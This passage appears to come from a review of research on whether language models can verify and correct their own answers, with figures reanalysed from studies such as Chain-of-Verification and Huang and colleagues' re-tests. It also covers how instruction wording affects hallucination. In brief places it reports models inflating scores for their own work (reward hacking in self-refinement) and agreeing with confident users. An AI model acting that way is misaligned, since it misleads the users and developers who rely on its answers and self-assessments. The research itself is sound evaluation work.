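The easier set has 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", each with about 600 correct answers in the Wikidata database. Llama 65B's drafts averaged 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones per question, a precision of 0.17. After two-step verification, the averages were 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong, a precision of 0.36. The revised lists were much more reliable, but they had only about one name each on average.

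The number of wrong names fell by 77% and the number of correct ones by 36%, whereas random deletions would have cut both by about the same share and left precision at 0.17. On the harder set, which asks for things like the endemic orchids of Vietnam, the factored version raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22, while the number of correct items per list fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Some of the printed counts for this set must contain an error, because the two-step version's 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong items per list would give a precision of 0.49 instead of the reported 0.21.

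Biographies are a better test of what happens to a normal text. Dhuliawala and colleagues scored them with an automatic version of FActScore. Multiplying the score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of the correct and wrong facts in each biography. (It is rough because FActScore averages the percentages of individual biographies.)

| | FActScore | Facts per biography | Correct | Wrong |
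|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| PerplexityAI (with search) | 61.6% | 40.8 | 25.1 | 15.7 |

The best version raised the score by more than 15 points, although the number of correct facts fell slightly, from 9.3 to 8.8. Nearly all of the gain came from having about four fewer wrong facts per biography. Some wrong facts may have been corrected while some right ones were lost, but the totals show no net gain in knowledge. This is still impressive as editing, because it eliminated about half of the errors and lost about one correct fact in twenty. Much of the improvement seems to come from the extra comparison step, since the plain factored version left more errors and lost more correct facts.

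Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether texts score better simply because they are shorter. They cut the long biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, and its FActScore rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%, so brevity alone does not explain the gain. The test concerns precision and does not address the criticism that FActScore does not account for what a text leaves out.

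PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 61.6% on precision, almost ten points below Llama 65B with factor-and-revise, but it supplied nearly three times as many correct facts. On F1@20, which combines precision with coverage, the averages in the table would give Llama about 0.51 before verification and 0.54 after it, and PerplexityAI about 0.76. PerplexityAI also had higher precision on very rare facts, where a model's memory is least reliable.

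The automatic scorer may also have underrated PerplexityAI. In the original FActScore study, human annotators gave PerplexityAI 71.5%, ten points more than the automatic scorer did, while the two methods differed by less than two points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether the scorer underrated the revised Llama biographies by as much. PerplexityAI's human score would put it level with them, so the claim that verification beat search is uncertain.

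In one of the four tests, verification did more than delete content. The test used 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. The factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. Deletion can't raise recall, so the model must have added correct answers that were missing from its drafts. This fits the earlier distinction between facts a model lacks and facts it fails to recall. Dhuliawala and colleagues had picked simple factual questions that the model was more likely to be able to answer, so verification probably had more failed recall to repair than it would have had with obscure questions.

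*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces ChatProtect, another 2023 method, which explicitly aims to delete contradictory information. A model writes each sentence of a text a second time, given the same preceding text and part of the original statement. A model then judges whether the two sentences contradict each other and, if they do, removes the conflicting information. For example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born in the United States on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. The revised sentence says only that he was born in the United States. The edit is sound because both dates were wrong (he was born in 1957), but it leaves the reader without a date. After three rounds, the program deletes any sentence that still seems contradictory.

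Mündler and colleagues tested their method for removing contradictions on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, written by four models. They found contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. With ChatGPT as the judge, the method removed between 76% and 90% of the contradictions, depending on which model had written the text, and kept at least 95% of the "informative" sentences. A sentence counts as informative if no contradiction turned up, even if it is false and the model repeats it consistently. The test therefore measures consistency and doesn't show how much more accurate the texts became. Two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, so every contradiction the method correctly identifies exposes an error, but the method misses errors that a model makes consistently.

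### Why separate questions help

Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's first lists were correct, but when Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model answer a verification question about each name, it got about 70% right. Part of the difference is probably due to the direction of the question. To list politicians born in Boston, the model has to go from a city to people, while a verification question gives a person and asks for the city, the order in which biographies usually present the fact. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in much newer models.

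The 70% figure also explains the size of the effect fairly well. If the model answers single questions equally reliably for names that belong on the list and names that do not, verification should keep about 70% of the correct names and remove at least 70% of the wrong ones. It should remove more than 70% because a mistaken answer about a wrong name will often be another wrong city, which also removes the name. The observed figures were 64% and 77%. By the same reasoning, for obscure people, whose birthplaces the model has not learned, verification would delete correct and wrong names alike, because single questions would be no more reliable than the list.

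The form of the question also seemed to matter. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" makes the model retrieve a place, whereas "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" supplies one, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such suggestions, true or false. In the factored version, precision on the harder lists was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version it was 0.15 with both, perhaps because the model could already see an answer in the draft. With 55 short lists, a difference of three points is only a few names, so the evidence for open questions is thin, though the explanation is plausible and using them takes no extra work.

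### Scores and hints as feedback

Other inventors tried to improve the criticism. In *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a three-loop procedure for answering medical questions without consulting a medical source. In the first loop, the model writes background knowledge about the question, and a scorer rates how factual this text is, using the probability that a language model assigns to it after a prompt asking for factual knowledge. If the score is below a threshold, the model receives the score and tries again. The second loop does the same for the answer's consistency with the background knowledge. The third checks whether the answer addresses the question, and if it does not, the process starts again from the first loop.

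By automatic measures, the gains were large on all five medical question sets. For one measure, a trained classifier scores an answer 1 if it follows from the reference text, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it contradicts the text. On PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from research articles, ChatGPT's average rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and the average for Alpaca-LoRA, a small model, rose from 0.09 to 0.46. Human raters saw much less improvement in factual accuracy. The share of sentences that contradicted the references or that the raters could not verify fell from 8.1% to 6.3% for ChatGPT and from 8.7% to 7.4% for Vicuna, another small model. For Vicuna, the share of answers that were on topic but did not answer the question fell more sharply, from 6% to 2%. The loops seem to have improved the relevance of some answers more than their accuracy, and either improvement can raise a score based on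 comparing an answer with a reference.

Ji and colleagues also tested the procedure with parts removed. Without the scoring and rewriting steps, ChatGPT got 0.52, below the 0.59 it got by answering directly, so writing out background knowledge did not help by itself. A vague request to refine the text raised this to 0.55. Naming the fault, such as weak factual support, raised it to 0.67, and adding the numerical score raised it to 0.68. Self-Refine reports a similar pattern on sentiment reversal, with scores of 43.2 for specific feedback, 31.2 for generic feedback and 0 for no feedback.

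Specific feedback can also give the answer away. For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) collected 500 difficult requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, 100 for each of five types. The types include questions about things the model cannot know (such as "Where am I located?"), requests for images or sound, and questions that contain a mistake. They kept only requests on which a weak model, Alpaca, had hallucinated. Several models then answered under three conditions: directly, after a general instruction to correct hallucinations, and after an instruction that also described the kind of hallucination that type of request tends to cause. Hallucination rates were generally lower with the general instruction than with direct answers, and lower still with the more specific instruction.

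The grading rules make this result hard to interpret as a gain in accuracy. GPT-4 judged the answers, and an answer passed if it agreed with a reference or openly admitted that the model could not do what the user wanted. That admission is the right response to a question about the user's location but an abstention on a difficult maths problem, and the published rates do not separate the two. The hint is also outside help, because it depends on a label that GPT-4 assigned and people checked, and ordinary users do not label their questions this way. GPT-4 was not a very reliable judge either. In samples of 20 answers per model, it agreed with human experts on 17 from GPT-3.5 and only 14 from GPT-4 Turbo.

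### Tests on newer models

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of Chain-of-Verification and other methods, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These models are at least a generation newer than Llama 65B, though newer ones have since replaced them too. Chain-of-Verification raised average accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and lowered it from 80.0% to 78.5% on CommonsenseQA. Asking the models to reason step by step gave 83.3% on HotpotQA, so Chain-of-Verification had no advantage there over a prompt that needs much less computation.

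The gains were larger on maths (4 to 10 points, depending on the set) and largest on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. The GPQA figure needs caution, because the questions normally have four options and random guessing would score 25%. A baseline below that suggests that the models failed for some reason other than lack of knowledge, such as giving answers in a form that the grader did not accept. Tie and colleagues also give a different figure for this gain in their text than in their table. They found that methods of this kind left DeepSeek-V3 close to its baseline on most sets, which they attribute to the checking that the model already does as part of its reasoning. If they are right, a separate verification loop should add less to current models, many of which reason at length before they answer.

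Researchers still use Chain-of-Verification, but often to study something other than factual recall. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the factored version as a baseline for maths, with two to four questions and a single correction. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to programming problems and story writing with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The output generally became more varied, by up to about 12% for the smallest Llama model, while the share of programs that were correct and met all the constraints hardly changed. These results are not evidence of better fact-checking, but they show that the method does more than delete content.

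Revision is well suited to code, because a program either works or fails. Liu, Moh and Moh (2026), in *Reason, Review, Repeat*, gave 141 coding problems to Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5 Coder. They compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning and with a longer procedure that adds phases of review, optimisation and testing. Both kinds of reasoning improved accuracy, by around 3% to 15%, and the longer procedure improved it most. Whether this is evidence for self-refinement depends on how the tests were run. If a computer ran them, the model received outside information that it would not have when answering a closed-book question. If the model only predicted the results, the gain came from its own checking. Liu and colleagues also count any plausible but incorrect program as a hallucination, so their result concerns errors of reasoning at least as much as false beliefs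 about the world.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) compares several ways of making a model more careful with factual questions, including self-consistency, and finds that they reduce wrong answers mainly by making the model abstain, and that they also lose many correct answers. Its own method loses fewer correct answers but requires training the model to do the verification, so it lacks the main attraction of self-refinement, which is that anyone who can prompt a model can use it.

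## Controlled re-tests of self-correction

A revised answer can be better than the first draft for reasons other than self-criticism. The method may have used the answer key to decide when to stop, it may have had more attempts than the method it was compared with, or the prompt for the first draft may have been poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-ran several published methods and removed these advantages one at a time. The models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2) are several generations old, but the controls apply to any model.

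### Revision without the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three question sets: GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each) and HotpotQA (used here as a closed-book test). The model reviewed its answer and then answered again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the experimenters used the answer key to decide when to stop, as earlier studies had done, and in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

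| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26 | 29 | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49 | 59 | 49 | 43 |

Revision raised every score when it used the answer key and none when it didn't. HotpotQA is the closest of the three to a test of hallucination, and GPT-4's score on it rose from 49% to 59% with the key but fell to 43% without it. The set has only 100 questions, which Huang and colleagues thought too few for a closer analysis, so the fall amounts to six questions. This result is better evidence that revision failed to help than that it did harm.

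On multiple-choice questions, the answer key helps even a model that only guesses. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong at first, leaving four untried options on each of those. Two random picks among the four would find the right answer half the time and raise accuracy to 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for the supposed self-correction.

GPT-3.5's fall to 38.1% on the same questions needs a different explanation. Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to find problems with the answer can push the model towards one of them. They also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% on maths after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less, and with the mildest prompt, which asked it to verify the answer and explain, it ended half a point lower on both maths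 and CommonSenseQA, or one question in each sample of 200. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model and the wording, but no prompt produced a gain.

### Equal numbers of answers and equally good prompts

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Three copies debating for two rounds produce nine answers, but the original study compared debate with a self-consistency baseline of only three. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and gave self-consistency the same number of answers as debate. A single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. With six answers, debate scored 83.2% and self-consistency 85.3%; with nine, the scores were 83.0% and 88.2%.

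Debate improved on a single answer, but a simple majority vote on the same answers (self-consistency) did better. This comparison has been tested here only on maths, where answers are short and easy to match. On factual questions, a vote would repeat any error that most of the samples share, so self-consistency may have less of an advantage over debate, or none.

The remaining control used Self-Refine's keyword task, where the original draft prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all the given words, but the feedback step had the model check for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues re-ran the task with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the draft prompt asking for all the words, and the drafts scored 81.8% before any revision. Revising these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1% and took seven calls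 instead of one.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned such controls into a checklist. What a fair test requires depends on the claim:

- To show that a model can correct itself unaided, an experiment must use no answer key and must start from the best answers the model can give with the same information.
- To show that outside information helps revision, the first answer must have access to that information too, where this is practical. A system that searches the web only after drafting fails this test, because it could have searched before. Running a draft program passes, since there is nothing to run until the draft exists.
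- To show that the whole procedure is worth using, it must beat strong alternatives, such as self-consistency, at a similar cost.

Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the accuracy of the criticism, not only of the final answers. Many of the early successes do not meet these standards. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers. Self-Refine gave the model weak or even wrong instructions and examples for some first drafts, but suitable ones for the revision. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to May 2024 that showed successful self-correction on general tasks from prompted feedback alone. They make an exception for tasks that are unusually easy to check, including the lists that Chain-of-Verification breaks into separate questions.

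The checklist also requires studies that report failure to have used strong prompts for the revision. Kamoi and colleagues note that most studies, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used simple prompts.

### Neutral prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) centre their reply on this objection in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" as the place to find a snake in tall grass. It switched to "tropical forest" when told to find problems with its answer and improve it, but kept "field" when told only to verify the answer.

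Liu and colleagues compared the fault-finding prompts with prompts that ask whether the answer is correct or incorrect, and with the most neutral prompts, which avoid both words. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero because randomness can change a model's verdict on its own answer. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.9% to 66.3% with the fault-finding prompts and to 72.6% with the correct-or-incorrect prompts. The model scored 76.0% with the most neutral prompts.

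This is good evidence that leading prompts caused much of the damage, but the remaining benefit is small. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 answered only one more of the 1,221 questions correctly after revision. Across six sets of questions, the four main models' average gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues report as statistically significant. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it first answered without explaining its reasoning. Revision with reasoning raised this to 75.92%, using three calls in total. The model got the same score with one call when the first prompt asked it to reason.

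Some individual gains were much larger. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA, but Liu and colleagues supplied the passages containing the facts, so this grounded task provides little evidence about recall from memory. On GSM8K, a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights rose from 74.5% to 88.6%. Its first score was well below the 85.2% of the 3-billion-weight model in the same family, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the format of the answers, lowered that score.

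### Newer models and checkable tasks

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, make a stronger case, using five newer models and tasks chosen because revision seemed likely to suit them. The clearest example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause of the formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can check each clause separately. A set of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge and reasoning, is at the other extreme.

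Stav and colleagues report the share of all questions whose answers changed from wrong to right, and the share whose answers changed from right to wrong. Dividing the first figure by the share of initial answers that were wrong gives the repair rate used in the earlier formula for revision. Dividing the second by the share of initial answers that were right gives the spoiling rate.

| | SAT accuracy | Wrong repaired | Right spoiled | HLE accuracy | Wrong repaired | Right spoiled |
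|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

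The models self-corrected successfully on the SAT problems, repairing at least half of their errors and keeping nearly all their correct solutions.

On HLE, all five scores rose too, but only the gains of DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite were statistically significant, and the rates at which answers were lost and repaired are much less encouraging. DeepSeek lost 63% of its correct answers and repaired only 17% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose because it started with more than six wrong answers for every right one. At these rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 22%. This pattern could arise if the model were largely guessing again, which tends to raise a very low score on a multiple-choice test.

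Stav and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has 23 kinds of difficult problems, and had two strong models rate how easy the answers to each kind are to check. Gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport and 4.3 on film recommendations. None of the benchmarks tests plain factual recall, but the losses on tasks where the model has little to check suggest that self-correction may do poorly there too.

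The comparison meets only part of the checklist. The model revised its answers without an answer key, and Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task. But on part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, they first told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", then invited it in later prompts to examine and fix its reasoning. Their SAT revision prompt likewise included an instruction to check every clause, which could have been in the first prompt. They also did not compare revision with self-consistency. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra reasoning that a better first prompt might have produced.

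*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) compared self-refinement with self-consistency on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, and the results differed by model. Self-refinement raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 80.1% to 89.6%, while self-consistency raised it to 84.4%. For Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, self-refinement lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.3% to 67.8%, while self-consistency raised it to 79.6%. The other two open models showed the same pattern.

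Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at criticising their own work, and that revision lets a model look at the image again. If so, the gains are stronger evidence about grounded tasks, where the model can recheck its source, than about recall from memory. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 211 questions, so Gemini's gain is about 20 answers. Ahmadpour and colleagues do not show that the two methods used equal numbers of calls, so the result is only a partial exception to the finding that voting beats revision.

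### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

Kamoi and colleagues blame most failures on poor feedback. A direct way to examine this is to measure separately whether a model notices an error, locates it, and repairs it. Li (2026) attempted this in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and three models: DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
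|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Repaired in one try | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Repaired after the model located the error | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Detection rates did not match repair rates. Claude called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect but repaired 29% of them when asked to check and correct its work. It may have solved the problems again without recognising particular mistakes. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong solutions but repaired about the same share as Claude. The 82% is hard to interpret, however, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

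Li's main finding is that the most accurate model, DeepSeek, was the worst at correcting itself. Li suggests that a strong model's few remaining errors are deep ones, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, and they may be poor at this. Li concludes that hints about the location of the error hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with the hint and five without it. The hints came from the models themselves, so the other two may have done worse with them only because the hints often pointed to the wrong step.

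The high three-round figures probably depend on the answer key. Li counts the maximum success rate across the rounds, which suggests that a problem counted as repaired if any attempt was right. If three tries each succeeded independently at the one-try rate, at least one would be right for 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's, close to the reported 68% and 61%.

Because Li retried only wrong answers, the experiment cannot show whether revision would raise overall accuracy. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 errors in one try, so its accuracy would fall if revision also spoiled more than about 14% of its 332 correct solutions. DeepSeek corrected five, so spoiling just over 1% of its 470 correct solutions would lower its accuracy.

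### Facts recalled from memory

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether revision can recover a forgotten fact, which the tests of logic and school maths don't show. Its results are more favourable than those of Huang and colleagues would suggest. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, 7,227 TriviaQA questions and had it answer without reasoning step by step. The model then saw its own answer, judged it correct or incorrect, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most likely words, so the gain did not come from random variation in sampling.

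The model accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of those it had accepted. Roughly a third of the changed wrong answers became right. Overall, revision corrected about one in six wrong answers and made very few correct answers wrong. Abstention cannot explain a rise in accuracy, so some of the first errors were evidently failures of recall.

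Several differences may explain why revision helped here but hurt in the earlier tests. The questions offered no tempting wrong options, the prompt asked for a simple verdict, and the model rarely rejected its own answers, which protected the correct ones. But the study didn't include a self-consistency baseline or ask for reasoning in the first prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovers many facts that strong models fail to recall directly, so revision may offer nothing beyond a better first attempt.

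Re-asking a model more than once seems to add little. *Not One Belief* (2026) follows 81 TriviaQA answers by Qwen2.5-7B that were wrong at first and still wrong after one re-ask. Further re-asking had corrected one of them by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none. When the prompt contained the right answer, the model gave it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording, so it was able to change its answer. The low repair rate is unsurprising, because the sample excluded errors that the first re-ask had corrected.

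The same experiment then used a prompt that let the model abstain. The model abstained on 94% of the stubborn errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, ran up to five rounds of self-correction with six models, from the tiny SmolLM2 to Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their two tests was a small version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. When models wrote free-text answers, the first one or two rounds replaced some misconceptions with true statements. Later rounds increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy levelled off or fell. When models chose from a list, they changed few answers, right or wrong, so most errors remained. These results give users little reason to revise a free-text answer beyond the second round.

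### Bias towards a model's own output

Gemma accepted 68% of its own errors, possibly because models favour what they have written. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by showing Gemma wrong answers that it had not produced. They measured how well it separated right from wrong answers using d′, which is 0 when the two cannot be told apart. The score was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones from elsewhere, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question.

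A model that misses its own errors more often than errors from other sources is not necessarily biased towards its own work. Such an error is, by construction, the answer the model rated most likely, so it should also look more convincing on review than an error someone else picked. Either way, the model is least likely to catch its own errors, which are the ones users most need it to correct.

The bias can also build up over several rounds. In one version of self-refinement, the model scores each revision and keeps it only if it scores higher than the previous text. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tracks the average error and the skew of such scores, and concludes that self-refinement amplifies the model's bias towards its own output. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) cites several studies in which models gave inflated scores to their own work, but only limited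 evidence that chat assistants prefer their own answers to those of people or other models. Even so, a developer should not treat a rising self-assigned score as a sign of rising accuracy, or use it alone to decide when to stop.

### Models that already revise before answering

*First Try Matters* (2025) examines what models that reason at length before replying do after the first complete answer appears in their reasoning. More than 90% of the later checks confirmed that answer, right or wrong, and mostly fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The checks made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all the text the models generated and improved accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking might have been more useful.

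*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even weaker self-correction in DeepSeek-R1. Checks made after the model reached an answer corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new information about what had gone wrong.

These counts exclude corrections a model makes before its first answer, so they do not show that long reasoning is useless. They suggest that it helps mostly before the first answer, which fits the explanation Tie and colleagues gave for DeepSeek-V3's small gain from a separate verification loop.

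## Experiments that vary the wording of instructions

If reasoning helps mostly before the first answer, the instruction that shapes that answer may matter more than any later request to revise it. The cleanest test is to give a model the same questions under two differently worded instructions and compare the answers. Some studies instead use different questions for each wording, which works only if the groups of questions are large and equally hard.

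### Short answers and confident users

Phare is a set of tests for hallucination, social bias and harmful advice, built by the company Giskard in English, French and Spanish. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) ran it on 17 models that do not reason at length before answering, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. One part has 876 questions drawn from satirical material, such as which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model answered "Italy" and invented a confidential agreement called "Colère".

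About half of the questions came with a neutral instruction, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". The others came with an instruction to be brief, such as to answer in a few words. Resistance to misinformation was significantly lower with the instruction to be brief in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. With about 440 questions per group, chance can produce a difference of six or seven points for a single model, so the other six models may also have been affected, but to a lesser degree.

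Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the effect to lack of space, since a model that has to be brief can't point out the false premise, explain the error and give the right information, so it gives a short wrong answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the graders would have accepted "No such plan exists", which is only four words. A request for a few words may also suggest to the model that a short answer, such as a name, exists. Testing an instruction to answer briefly but point out any false premise would help separate the two explanations.

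The score is also narrower than accuracy, because where a question could be taken seriously, the graders accepted any answer that did not repeat the satire as fact, even a wrong one. Phare also has 679 ordinary questions from news sites and Wikipedia, but the reported effect of brevity concerns only the satirical ones. It therefore does not show that short answers make models worse at recalling facts in general.

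Le Jeune and colleagues also varied the user's tone, using 580 false or controversial claims about subjects such as alternative medicine and UFO sightings. Some prompts were hesitant ("I heard somewhere that...") and others were confident ("My teacher, who's extremely smart, explained to me that..."). Ten of the 17 models refuted significantly fewer claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. Dora suggests that training on human feedback may have taught models to agree with users. However, part of the effect may come from whether the user asked for a check, because most of the hesitant prompts asked whether the claim was true, while confident ones such as "Did you know that...?" often did not.

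All three Claude models resisted the confident tone but did significantly worse when told to be brief. Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. Developers therefore can't assume that a model robust to one change of wording is robust to another.

### Instructions to follow the source

Wording had a large effect on a grounded task in which the source contradicted what models had learned to expect. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) had ten language models draw diagrams of four business processes, such as handling a complaint. The source was either a written description or an event log, which records the order in which steps happened. Besides the ordinary version of each process, they made one with the steps reversed and one with the step names shuffled. The reversed sales process starts with the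 company confirming the order and ends with the customer's first inquiry.

Ten language models produced diagrams of four processes from sources that described two altered versions of each. A diagram counted as a hallucination if it resembled the ordinary process more than the altered one described in the source. Each model worked from the same sources twice, the second time with an added instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely fully on the input. With this instruction, hallucinations fell from 27 to 13 of 80 diagrams (34% to 16%) when the sources were written descriptions, and from 20 to 10 of 80 (25% to 12.5%) when they were event logs.

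Reducing hallucinations did not always make the diagrams more faithful to the source. Kourani and colleagues scored each diagram's similarity to the correct one from 0 to 1. Averaged over the ten language models, the stricter instruction raised this score from 0.21 to 0.37 for shuffled descriptions, but only from 0.46 to 0.47 for reversed ones. For the reversed booking process, for example, the instruction made the diagrams less similar to the ordinary process (from 0.45 to 0.22), but also slightly less similar to the process described in the source (from 0.13 to 0.09). Similarly, revising biographies with Chain-of-Verification removed many errors but produced no net gain in correct facts.

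On ordinary descriptions, the strict instruction raised the score for five language models and lowered it for the other five, and the average barely changed. The instruction therefore seems to do little harm when the source is conventional, although four processes are a small sample.

### The authors of research papers

Changing the wording had almost no effect in a closed-book test. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 research papers and asked who wrote them. Their main error rate is the share of all names on the true list or the model's list that appear on only one of the two. It was above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

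Zhong and colleagues then tried three prompts with DeepSeek-R1 on the same 1,004 papers. The original prompt only described the task, another stressed care and accuracy, and a third told the model to act as a seasoned expert. The average error rates were 86.4%, 86.2% and 86.8%. When the error rate was computed in four other ways, it varied by at most 1.4 percentage points across the prompts.

Although the prompts failed, GPT-4o could often recognise a paper's authors when it had four lists to choose from. For papers with at most two citations, its accuracy was 79% after a correction for guessing. It was still 53% when each wrong list replaced one author with a real collaborator of the first author. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the errors are failures of recall rather than gaps in knowledge.

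Rewording can in principle repair failed recall, but there are three possible reasons it didn't here. A plea for care contains no information about the paper, unlike the multiple-choice question, which contains the authors' names. The prompts also required a list of names and didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so a model that became more cautious had no way to show it. Finally, this part of the study used a single model, which already reasons before it answers.

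### The framing of impossible requests

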